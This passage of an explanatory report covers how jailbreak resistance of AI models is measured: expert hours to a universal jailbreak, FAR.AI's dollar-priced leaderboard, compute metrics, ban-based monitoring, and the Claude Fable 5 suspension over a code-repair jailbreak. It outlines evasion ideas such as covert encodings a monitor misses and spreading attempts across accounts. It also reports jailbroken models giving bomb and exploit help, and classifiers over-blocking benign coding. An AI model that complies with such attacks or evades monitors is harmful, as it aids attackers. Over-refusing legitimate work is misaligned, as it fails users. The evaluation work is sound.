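Private reporting leaves the public record incomplete. AISI does not name the systems in its published comparisons, so readers cannot tell which company's safeguards took 10 minutes to break. Named results appear mainly in system cards, the safety reports companies publish with their models.

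### Hours to a universal jailbreak

AISI's main measure is expert time, the working time skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak. The table combines figures from AISI's report and Davies's talk. The times from the talk are approximate.

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both attacked for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
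| One model, attacked for other harms or for biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | About 30 |
| Recent models from two companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | About 10 |

The second row reflects where companies have spent their effort. A classifier trained to recognise biological weapons may do nothing about fraud or cyberattacks. AISI adds that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without annoying legitimate users. Protection was uneven even within categories, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

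Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are much harder to protect. Someone running a copy can easily remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate classifier, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded. The published summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI found early evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data helps, though it was unclear how well this would work in practice.

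Open-weight models also limit what a closed model's safeguards can achieve. AISI cites outside estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months. Once an open model has the same dangerous ability, an attacker no longer needs to get past the closed model's classifier. AISI still considers the delay valuable, because governments and companies can use it to prepare.

AISI found that more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, although some researchers had hoped that resistance would improve as models became more intelligent. It compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The relationship was weak, with differences in GPQA scores accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

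That figure comes from a selected set of past attacks, so it has some of the limits of a static test. Davies also calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. Still, the gaps in the table are far larger than the trend in the competition, and AISI attributes them mainly to the effort companies put into building and testing their defences. Greater capability can even help the attacker. If the model understands a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't, the attacker and the model can use it to communicate without the monitor recognising the danger.

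### What expert time measures

Expert time is easier to relate to a real attacker than a benchmark success rate because it covers the whole search, including what the testers learn from failed attempts. But Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric". It is rough partly because it depends on luck, since AISI gives only one time for each system and a second search might have taken much more or less time.

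A simple model indicates how much luck could matter. Suppose two systems are equally strong, and a tester is equally likely to succeed in any minute of searching. The probability that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is then

2 / (1 + r)

Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. A tenfold gap, like the one between the two companies, would occur by chance 18% of the time, so it is weak evidence if each time comes from one search. The 42-fold gap is more convincing, partly because AISI also reports how the testers succeeded. They broke the first system with an attack that was already public but needed a new one for the second.

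The two times therefore measure different things. The 10 minutes cover only finding and applying an attack that someone else had already invented, while the seven hours include inventing a new one. If the new jailbreak became public before the developer fixed the weakness, the next attacker might also need only minutes.

The testers' experience has a similar effect. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a comparable attack. Its testers have worked on these systems for years, and what they learn from attacking one helps them break the next one faster. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how testers at the private firms OpenAI hires also build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. A model could therefore take less time to break than its predecessor because the testers had improved, even if its safeguards were just as strong.

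The developer's help also shortens the search, because a tester who can read the monitor's reasoning learns why an attempt failed, while an ordinary user may see only a refusal. Nobody has published a measurement of how much time this saves, so the hours spent in an assisted test cannot be converted into the hours an outsider would need. They are more useful for comparing two versions of a system under the same conditions.

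Measuring an attack in expert hours also leaves out computing time. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Once the software exists, a search like this may require few hours of human work. As automated attacks improve, counting only human hours will increasingly understate the resources behind a successful attack.

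The recorded time ends when the model complies with most forbidden requests. AISI warns that compliance does not show that the answers are accurate or that a novice could use them. The time therefore measures how hard the safeguards are to bypass, which is only part of the risk.

### Results from 2026

The GPT-5.6 card, published in July 2026, has the most informative recent result. AISI tested the system over several rounds, and OpenAI made repairs between them. The testers had partial (grey-box) access to the system's internals. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the monitor's reasoning, and they received the classifiers' labels immediately.

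AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model found software vulnerabilities and developed ways to exploit them. The jailbreaks also did not seem to reduce the model's performance on public tests of hacking ability. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

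OpenAI's own testing shows why blocking known jailbreaks is not enough. With the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, the model completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The 0% result covers only that jailbreak, but AISI's testers kept finding new ones.

Biology may be better defended than cybersecurity. By the end of the 2025 collaboration, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to evade all of OpenAI's biological safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but the gap fits AISI's view that a category with many legitimate uses is harder to defend. Cybersecurity is such a category because finding a vulnerability is the same task whether the user intends to fix it or exploit it.

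AISI also tested the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model concludes from all the internal and external testing that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". This conclusion cannot be compared directly with the result for GPT-5.6, because "extremely difficult" could describe ten hours of expert work or a thousand.

Two months after the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a better result. Four private firms with grey-box access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which take into account how much of the model's ability survives the attack. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Its internal testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which may be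 why they found weaknesses that the firms missed. The card lists no jailbreak test by AISI, so it doesn't show whether the testers who broke GPT-5.6 in every round would have failed against Astra.

### Testing account monitoring and bans

Finding a jailbreak involves many failed attempts, most of which leave a record. Towards the end of the 2025 collaboration, AISI's testers triggered many moderation flags while developing each successful attack. OpenAI concluded that its usage monitoring would probably detect a criminal doing the same and eventually ban the account. But it had turned off bans for the testers, so this prediction was untested.

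In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that the institute's automated method had defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which human attackers had fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours. AISI used accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. It advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a defence that judges each interaction separately is difficult to protect against such attacks.

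Counting a user's flags can separate attackers from ordinary users much better than any single verdict. At the 0.05% flag rate from Anthropic's live trial, a user with 1,000 ordinary exchanges would receive half a flag on average. If the flags were independent, the chance of receiving ten or more would be less than one in a billion. An attacker with 80% of 200 attempts flagged would receive 160.

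False alarms are concentrated among certain users. If a security researcher's normal work triggered the classifier in 2% of exchanges, 1,000 exchanges would produce about 20 flags, enough to look like an attack. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" for this reason and offers vetted professionals separate access. It also has milder options than a ban, including human review and stricter blocking, and it can make Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

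Testers could begin to evaluate this layer by using the log of a successful search to check when the monitoring system would have stopped it. This would take little work, but it would be a static test because the people who produced the log had no reason to avoid flags. A real attacker might work more slowly, hide the attempts among harmless requests or divide them among several accounts. Products that other companies build on OpenAI's models are a further difficulty, because many people's requests can arrive through one customer's account. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier for each user but does not require it.

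An adaptive test would leave bans on and give the testers a limited number of accounts. The testers could then report how many accounts they lost, how many flags they triggered before their first success, and whether the developer intervened before or after they obtained dangerous answers. The number of legitimate users the same rules would ban would have to be measured separately. Testing with bans off would still be useful because testers find weaknesses in the classifiers faster that way, which gives the developer more to fix.

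Even a strict ban policy would mainly protect against people who develop a jailbreak on the monitored service. An attacker could develop one on another system first, although Jain and colleagues found that recorded attacks seldom work on a different model. Someone who gets a finished jailbreak from another person has a greater advantage, because it already evades the classifier and may trigger few flags or none. The developer then has to learn of the jailbreak another way, such as from a tester's report, and fix the weakness quickly.

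## The AI Security Leaderboard: robustness priced in dollars

AISI measures safeguards by the hours of expert work needed to break them, and it seldom names the companies. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, compared four named models by estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. This cost was under $300 for both SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way for either model would cost more than about $14,200, if the method can find one at all.

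### What counted as a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 72 requests from each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

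Three automatic graders judged each answer. To count as a successful attack, an answer had to comply with the request, address the attacker's actual goal, and contain at least half of the harmful points on a checklist. Checking only for a refusal no longer works, because OpenAI trains its models to respond to some dangerous questions with harmless advice.

FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the graders. The graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and would not count as universal. The totals for the weaker models are therefore probably too low. Missed successes are unlikely to explain the zeros. Of the labelled answers, 200 came from the older models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none of those was a successful jailbreak.

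### Known techniques in new combinations

The attacks came from a pool of 67 techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some can carry a harmful request by themselves. Others add an invented persona, encode the text or send a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

Timm and colleagues searched the possible combinations in two ways. For the random search, a program drew 1,000 combinations. For the expert-guided search, one experienced red-teamer chose 500, favouring techniques that had worked before. The testers had black-box access through the companies' ordinary programming interfaces and ran the tests in the weeks starting June 29 and July 13. They did not revise any attack in either search after seeing a reply.

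To save money, they tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where fewer than four succeeded. The remaining combinations had to succeed on half of 24 new requests before they were tried on all 72. The eight-request screen loses few good attacks. An attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it, while one that works 10% of the time has a 0.5% chance.

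Conditions were nearly identical for all four models, but in the initial screen Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a medium reasoning setting and the other two ran at a high one. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference worked against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that held up.

### What the two searches found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Average price, random search |
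|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

On Grok, 6.3% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal jailbreaks. On Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Someone with the expert's list would usually need only one or two tries on either model. Results from the two searches had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain, so random search was a good way to find the weak domains, but it greatly understated how weak they were.

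Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Gemini's system blocked 97–100% of plain biology requests before the model wrote anything, but at most 3% in the other domains. Grok's blocked 81–83% in biology, 39% in chemistry and under 10% elsewhere. These figures suggest that both companies run an input classifier aimed mainly at biology, although outsiders can't see why a request was blocked. A search with expert guidance had found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3. None turned up on Grok 4.5, but it was no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

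The security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom when it added them to its own security ranking in August.

### From the cost of a trial to a price

If a trial costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p trials on average, so

price per jailbreak = c / p

The random search found 63 jailbreaks for Grok at an average of $58 each, which implies a total cost of about $3,650, or $3.65 per combination. Gemini cost about $5.00 per combination and $278 per jailbreak. The two models cost similar amounts to test, so most of the difference in price comes from the success rate, which was 6.3% for Grok and 1.8% for Gemini. Because $58 is an average, an attacker who spent exactly that much on Grok would have about a 64% chance of success.

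FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what the $58 buys. It describes an attack that worked in every domain, but $58 is the price of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and Grok had no such jailbreak in biology.

Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and has to be sure that it is reliable. This attacker screens each combination on eight requests and tests the survivors on 103, enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The price is then roughly

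cost per request × requests per combination × combinations per success × redundancy

If 10% of combinations pass the screen, the average combination needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests instead of 103. The redundancy factor raises the price when the successes are variations on one idea, because a random search is less likely to find a single idea than one of ten separate ones.

By the careful estimate, a universal jailbreak in domains other than biology costs $102–206 on Grok and $307–581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. The choice of method matters a lot for single domains. Cyberattacks are Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but its most expensive by the careful estimate, at $206. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been near-copies of each other or only just reliable enough to count.

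### What a search without successes can bound

The formula c / p gives no price when no combination succeeds, because p could be anything from zero up to a small number. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the 3/n rule puts p below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. An attacker would then need to test at least 333 combinations on average, and the cost of testing them is a lower bound on the price.

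The bound applies only to random draws from this pool. Even within the pool, the zeros are compatible with as many as 300,000 working jailbreaks, which is 0.3% of the 100 million combinations. The bound is also on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay less. If the average were $14,200, someone who spent $1,420 would still have about a 10% chance of success.

The $14,200 bound also looks too high for an attacker who screens, because Timm and colleagues give the same bound for an attacker who runs all 103 requests on every combination. By their formula, screening should cut the cost to about a thirteenth when almost every combination fails early. If $14,200 is right without screening, the bound with screening would be about $1,100, or 5 to 11 times Grok's price. FAR.AI reports a gap of more than a hundredfold. The true gap could still be that large, since $1,100 would only be a minimum.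 The correction would not change the ranking of the models.

### Counting computation instead of dollars

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose measuring an attack by the computation it uses, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Running a model takes about 2NL operations, where N is its number of parameters and L the number of tokens, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. They add up the operations for every model in the attack, plot the success rate against the total, and report the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate.

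Measuring the computation an attack needs can separate models that look alike on attack success rate. An attack that applies published templates succeeded within ten tries 99% of the time on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 and 94% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version. But reaching 50% success took nearly three times as much computation on the larger model, 22.8 trillion operations compared with 8.2 trillion.

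The computation needed for GCG, the gradient-based attack, rose twentyfold. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much computation. Most of the rise therefore comes from the model's size rather than greater resistance. Measuring robustness in dollars has the same flaw, because a company that doubled its fees would double its model's measured robustness without improving any safeguard.

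The two proposals also treat failure differently. If an attack doesn't reach a 50% success rate within ten tries, Ehghaghi and colleagues record the required computation as infinite. They did so for GCG on the model Qwen3-4B, although the attack had already succeeded 36% of the time and might have passed 50% with more tries. FAR.AI's method of reporting a minimum is better, because running out of budget doesn't show that the model would withstand further attempts.

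The computation an attack uses doesn't change with a company's prices, but outsiders cannot calculate it for closed models whose size is secret, whereas they can read a dollar cost off a bill. Both measures leave out human labour, which AISI measures in expert-hours. FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has the toolkit and automatic graders, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

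### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, developers have no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them across models. FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard as a first common baseline. A model fails if a known or easily discovered attack from the pool reliably gets usable help in any of the five domains. A model that fails lacks protection its competitors already have, though passing does not certify that a model is secure.

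Timm and colleagues recommend that developers meet the standard with several layers of defence: training the model to put their instructions above a user's, running separate classifiers on prompts and answers, and monitoring the model's internal activations and written reasoning. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, would start by monitoring the reasoning. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that a jailbroken model usually still mentions the harmful task while it reasons, which gives a monitor something to detect.

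FAR.AI claims that defences already in use can fix every weakness it found. Two of the four models withstood the attacks, using methods that Anthropic and OpenAI have described publicly and improved for more than a year. Google and SpaceXAI have also managed to block misuse in biology. Gleave had doubted for most of a decade that anyone would solve adversarial robustness, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage against requests for long, detailed help. The attacker has to get the model to interpret the harmful request correctly and keep answering for thousands of tokens without triggering any monitor, which is much harder than making a model mislabel an image.

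The claim is plausible, but nobody has added these defences to Grok or Gemini and repeated the test. The leaderboard also does not measure false positives, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in all five domains before the model answered, and Gleave says it also sent his question about sake fermentation to a weaker model. He doubts that such wide margins can work for cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests are so similar.

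A public standard can also become a static test that developers train against. Timm and colleagues suggest using their method to generate training data for safeguards. FAR.AI plans to revise the list of attacks and held some back from the test.

### Attackers who can invent new techniques

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running a separate search against the live model for each one would have cost too much across so many combinations. Leaving them out can matter a lot. AISI's testers, who adapted their attacks and knew more about the safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch. Fable 5 had spent several weeks offline that summer after a reported jailbreak. Gleave thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break either company's safeguards.

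Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office also got past the safeguards on all four companies' chatbots in covert tests. They obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*). ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused at first (Brinsa, 2026, *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*). Two scenarios are too few to demonstrate a universal jailbreak, but some attackers may need only a narrow one.

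Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah objected that the leaderboard was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. Timm and colleagues accept part of this criticism, since they checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct. At least some such answers are correct. *BBC Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a licensed specialist built and detonated a pipe bomb using instructions the BBC had obtained from versions of Grok and Gemini in April. Most models refused when the BBC repeated its techniques four months later, but in October FAR.AI used similar techniques and again got detailed instructions from many models, including versions of Grok and Gemini.

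For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 12 tries on Gemini and about 49 on Astra. These rates are for single requests, so they cannot be converted into FAR.AI's prices for universal jailbreaks.

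## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic switched the model off for every customer. Before the release, red-teamers had spent thousands of hours testing its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The reported technique was much narrower, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether it justified withdrawing the model. Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the technique, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

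### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

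On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

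The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from both versions, including those living in the US and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

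The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that business customers had started moving to cheaper open-weight models in the meantime, and that a Chinese security company had announced tools it claimed were as good.

### What the testing before release had covered

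Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* lists the testers as the US government, the UK's AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. Together they attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours. CyberScoop reports 1,000 hours of testing by internal and external red teams, which may be only part of this work. None found a universal jailbreak, which for these tests meant a method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

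Suppose the testers spent 3,000 hours in total, and that skilled testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate. By the 3/n rule, finding none would still be compatible with a rate of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so attackers could exceed the testers' hours within days, although few of them would be as skilled. The company expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

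The result also did not rule out narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic said every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to them, and that it aimed only to keep jailbreaks narrow or make them very expensive to find. It planned to catch successful attacks through monitoring, and required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate those attacks. Within days of the launch, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 by prompting alone, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

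### Why Anthropic called the finding narrow

Fable 5's safeguards stopped it from examining software for security flaws when a user asked directly. Amazon's researchers found that the model would still repair flawed code, which requires finding the flaws first. The method worked with ordinary prompts and needed no access to the system's internals. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's account doesn't include the hours or cost of Amazon's work.

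Anthropic argued that the finding was minor by comparing Fable 5 with other models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon found the same behaviour in every leading model it tested, including its own.

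Anthropic divides non-universal jailbreaks into two groups. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to the probably harmless requests in the classifiers' safety margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. On June 12 Anthropic described Amazon's finding as a potential narrow jailbreak. By June 30 it had classified every jailbreak reported for Fable 5 as minor.

That seems right for finding the flaws, but less clearly right for the exploit code. When Anthropic published its classifier rules in July, it sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

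- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it, are normal work for security professionals but also what attackers do. Anthropic intends to block these until it can better restrict access to trusted users.
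- Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but still blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and fixing simple flaws, should go through.

A working demonstration of an exploit seems to belong in the high-risk category, even if a weaker model could have written it. The classifier therefore failed under Anthropic's own rules when it let the demonstration through, though this probably gave attackers nothing new.

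The comparisons also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Whether other models find the same easy flaws does not show what Fable 5 would have found in harder code. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities that set the underlying model apart, such as finding several flaws and combining them into one attack. A stronger test would have used the technique on software with flaws that only the unguarded Mythos 5 could find.

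### The case for and against withdrawing the model

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident" and could have avoided the controls by pausing access or starting on a fix.

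The government also had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from the weaker models that could do the same things. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the same level of capability. A gap in a more capable model's safeguards could matter more because it could give attackers access to greater capabilities. Zhang and colleagues also document the wider danger, describing a 2025 campaign in which suspected state-backed attackers used Claude to do most of the work in attempted break-ins at about thirty organisations.

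The evidence about this jailbreak was weaker. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used it, but the basis for that suspicion was unclear, according to Nolan. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic replied that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible for any company at present. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies would have to stop releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

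Most outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. The company had asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that the technique was simple, but that defenders need this kind of help. Moussouris also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed it. The signatories wrote that models of this class were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

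Amazon and the companies that called officials evidently took the finding more seriously. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI supports part of the government's complaint, though as a criticism of AI companies in general. He and a co-author write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to people who report jailbreaks, but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are and decide alone when to fix them.

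Some critics doubted the government's motives. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the order was really about security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The government and Anthropic had no agreed rule for the decision they were arguing over.

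Withdrawing a model after any jailbreak would be an easy rule to apply, but testers can find a narrow jailbreak for every model, so the rule would hardly distinguish between them. It would also punish companies that invite outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks makes most sense for weapons that take dozens of steps to build, since a narrow jailbreak helps with only a few of those steps. Waiting for a universal jailbreak is riskier with cyberattacks, where one serious flaw in widely used software may be enough and the attacker can quickly test whether an exploit works. Deciding whether to withdraw a model therefore requires evidence of both what the jailbreak unlocks and how many requests it works on.

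### The new classifier

Anthropic worked with the government on a classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, users get a notice and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead.

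The fix blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no rate. Moussouris had predicted this, writing that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem without making the model worse for defenders. An attacker and an honest programmer can send the same code with the same request. A classifier that reads only the conversation gives both the same score, so if it blocks 99% of the attacker's requests, it also blocks 99% of identical honest ones. It can tell the two apart only where the requests or answers differ, for example when an answer includes a working exploit. Otherwise, the developer needs to know who is asking, which is why Anthropic wants better ways to identify trusted users.

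The day after Fable 5 returned, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from using the best tools. Her objection is strongest for the flaws in Amazon's report. If other models can already find them, blocking Fable 5 barely hinders attackers but forces defenders who rely on it to switch models.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The company's post does not include CAISI's test results, the hours its researchers spent or the access they had. The earlier version received this praise even though it had let Amazon's technique through, so the safeguards could still have had other narrow jailbreaks that nobody had yet reported.

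### What 99% on a known technique shows about new ones

The 99% figure comes from a static test of one technique. It shows that someone who copies Amazon's method will usually fail, which is valuable because the press had described the method in detail. Anthropic did not say how many cases it tested or how much they varied. A patient attacker could still get through, but would gain little if, as Anthropic says, the answers the model still gives lack useful detail.

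An attacker who knows another technique doesn't have to use the one Anthropic fixed. If the second technique works half the time, cutting the first one's success rate from 100% to 1% still leaves that attacker with a 50% chance of success. OpenAI had the same problem with GPT-5.6, for which AISI kept finding new jailbreaks.

The repair could still help against some new techniques. If the classifier learned to recognise answers that reveal serious flaws, it should catch other prompts that produce such answers. If it learned mainly the wording and format of the examples in Amazon's report, a small change might get past it. Anthropic could distinguish these cases by testing the classifier on techniques kept out of its training, then asking red-teamers to adapt their attacks to it. Comparing how long they needed to find a bypass before and after the repair would give better evidence of its effect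 on new attacks than the 99% figure.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's testers did not find a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 after its return. This is only indirect evidence, because they used known techniques and were not looking for narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, and said it was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

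### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that companies and governments needed a common way to judge which jailbreaks were urgent. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, in July. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

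A jailbreak gets a score on each of four criteria. The right-hand column applies them to the public accounts of Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Helps even experts do much more than existing tools allow | Zero on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models did the same |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Middling: it might work on many programs, but mainly for finding flaws |
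| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique can produce an attack with little effort or skill in using AI | Mixed: the prompts were simple, but researchers did some of the later work by hand |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High: it was simple, and the press soon described it |

Capability gain depends on quality as well as difficulty. If a jailbroken model produces many suspected flaws and only an expert can tell which are real, the score falls because the attacker still needs that expertise. Breadth is zero if the technique works on only one flaw. Ease of weaponisation applies once the attacker has the technique, while discoverability measures how hard the technique is to obtain. A method that takes months of specialist work to discover, or that a trusted tester keeps secret, scores zero for discoverability.

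The four scores add up to a provisional level, but a zero for capability gain makes the level CJS-0 regardless of the other three. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would therefore be informational, however easy it was to discover and use. If a reviewer gave it even one point for capability gain, the other scores would count too, and at least discoverability would be high. Most of the disagreement about severity is therefore about whether the zero is correct, which depends on tests that Anthropic ran itself and on the fairly easy flaws that Amazon reported.

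Assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique revealed one critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer could not fix the jailbreak quickly, or if attackers could combine it with another. These exceptions address the main weakness of judging jailbreaks only by how universal they are.

The score also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would now score CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible as a measure of what an attacker gains, but it means that one company's weak safeguards can lower the severity of another's jailbreak, since the jailbreak adds little if a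 poorly guarded model already gives the same help.

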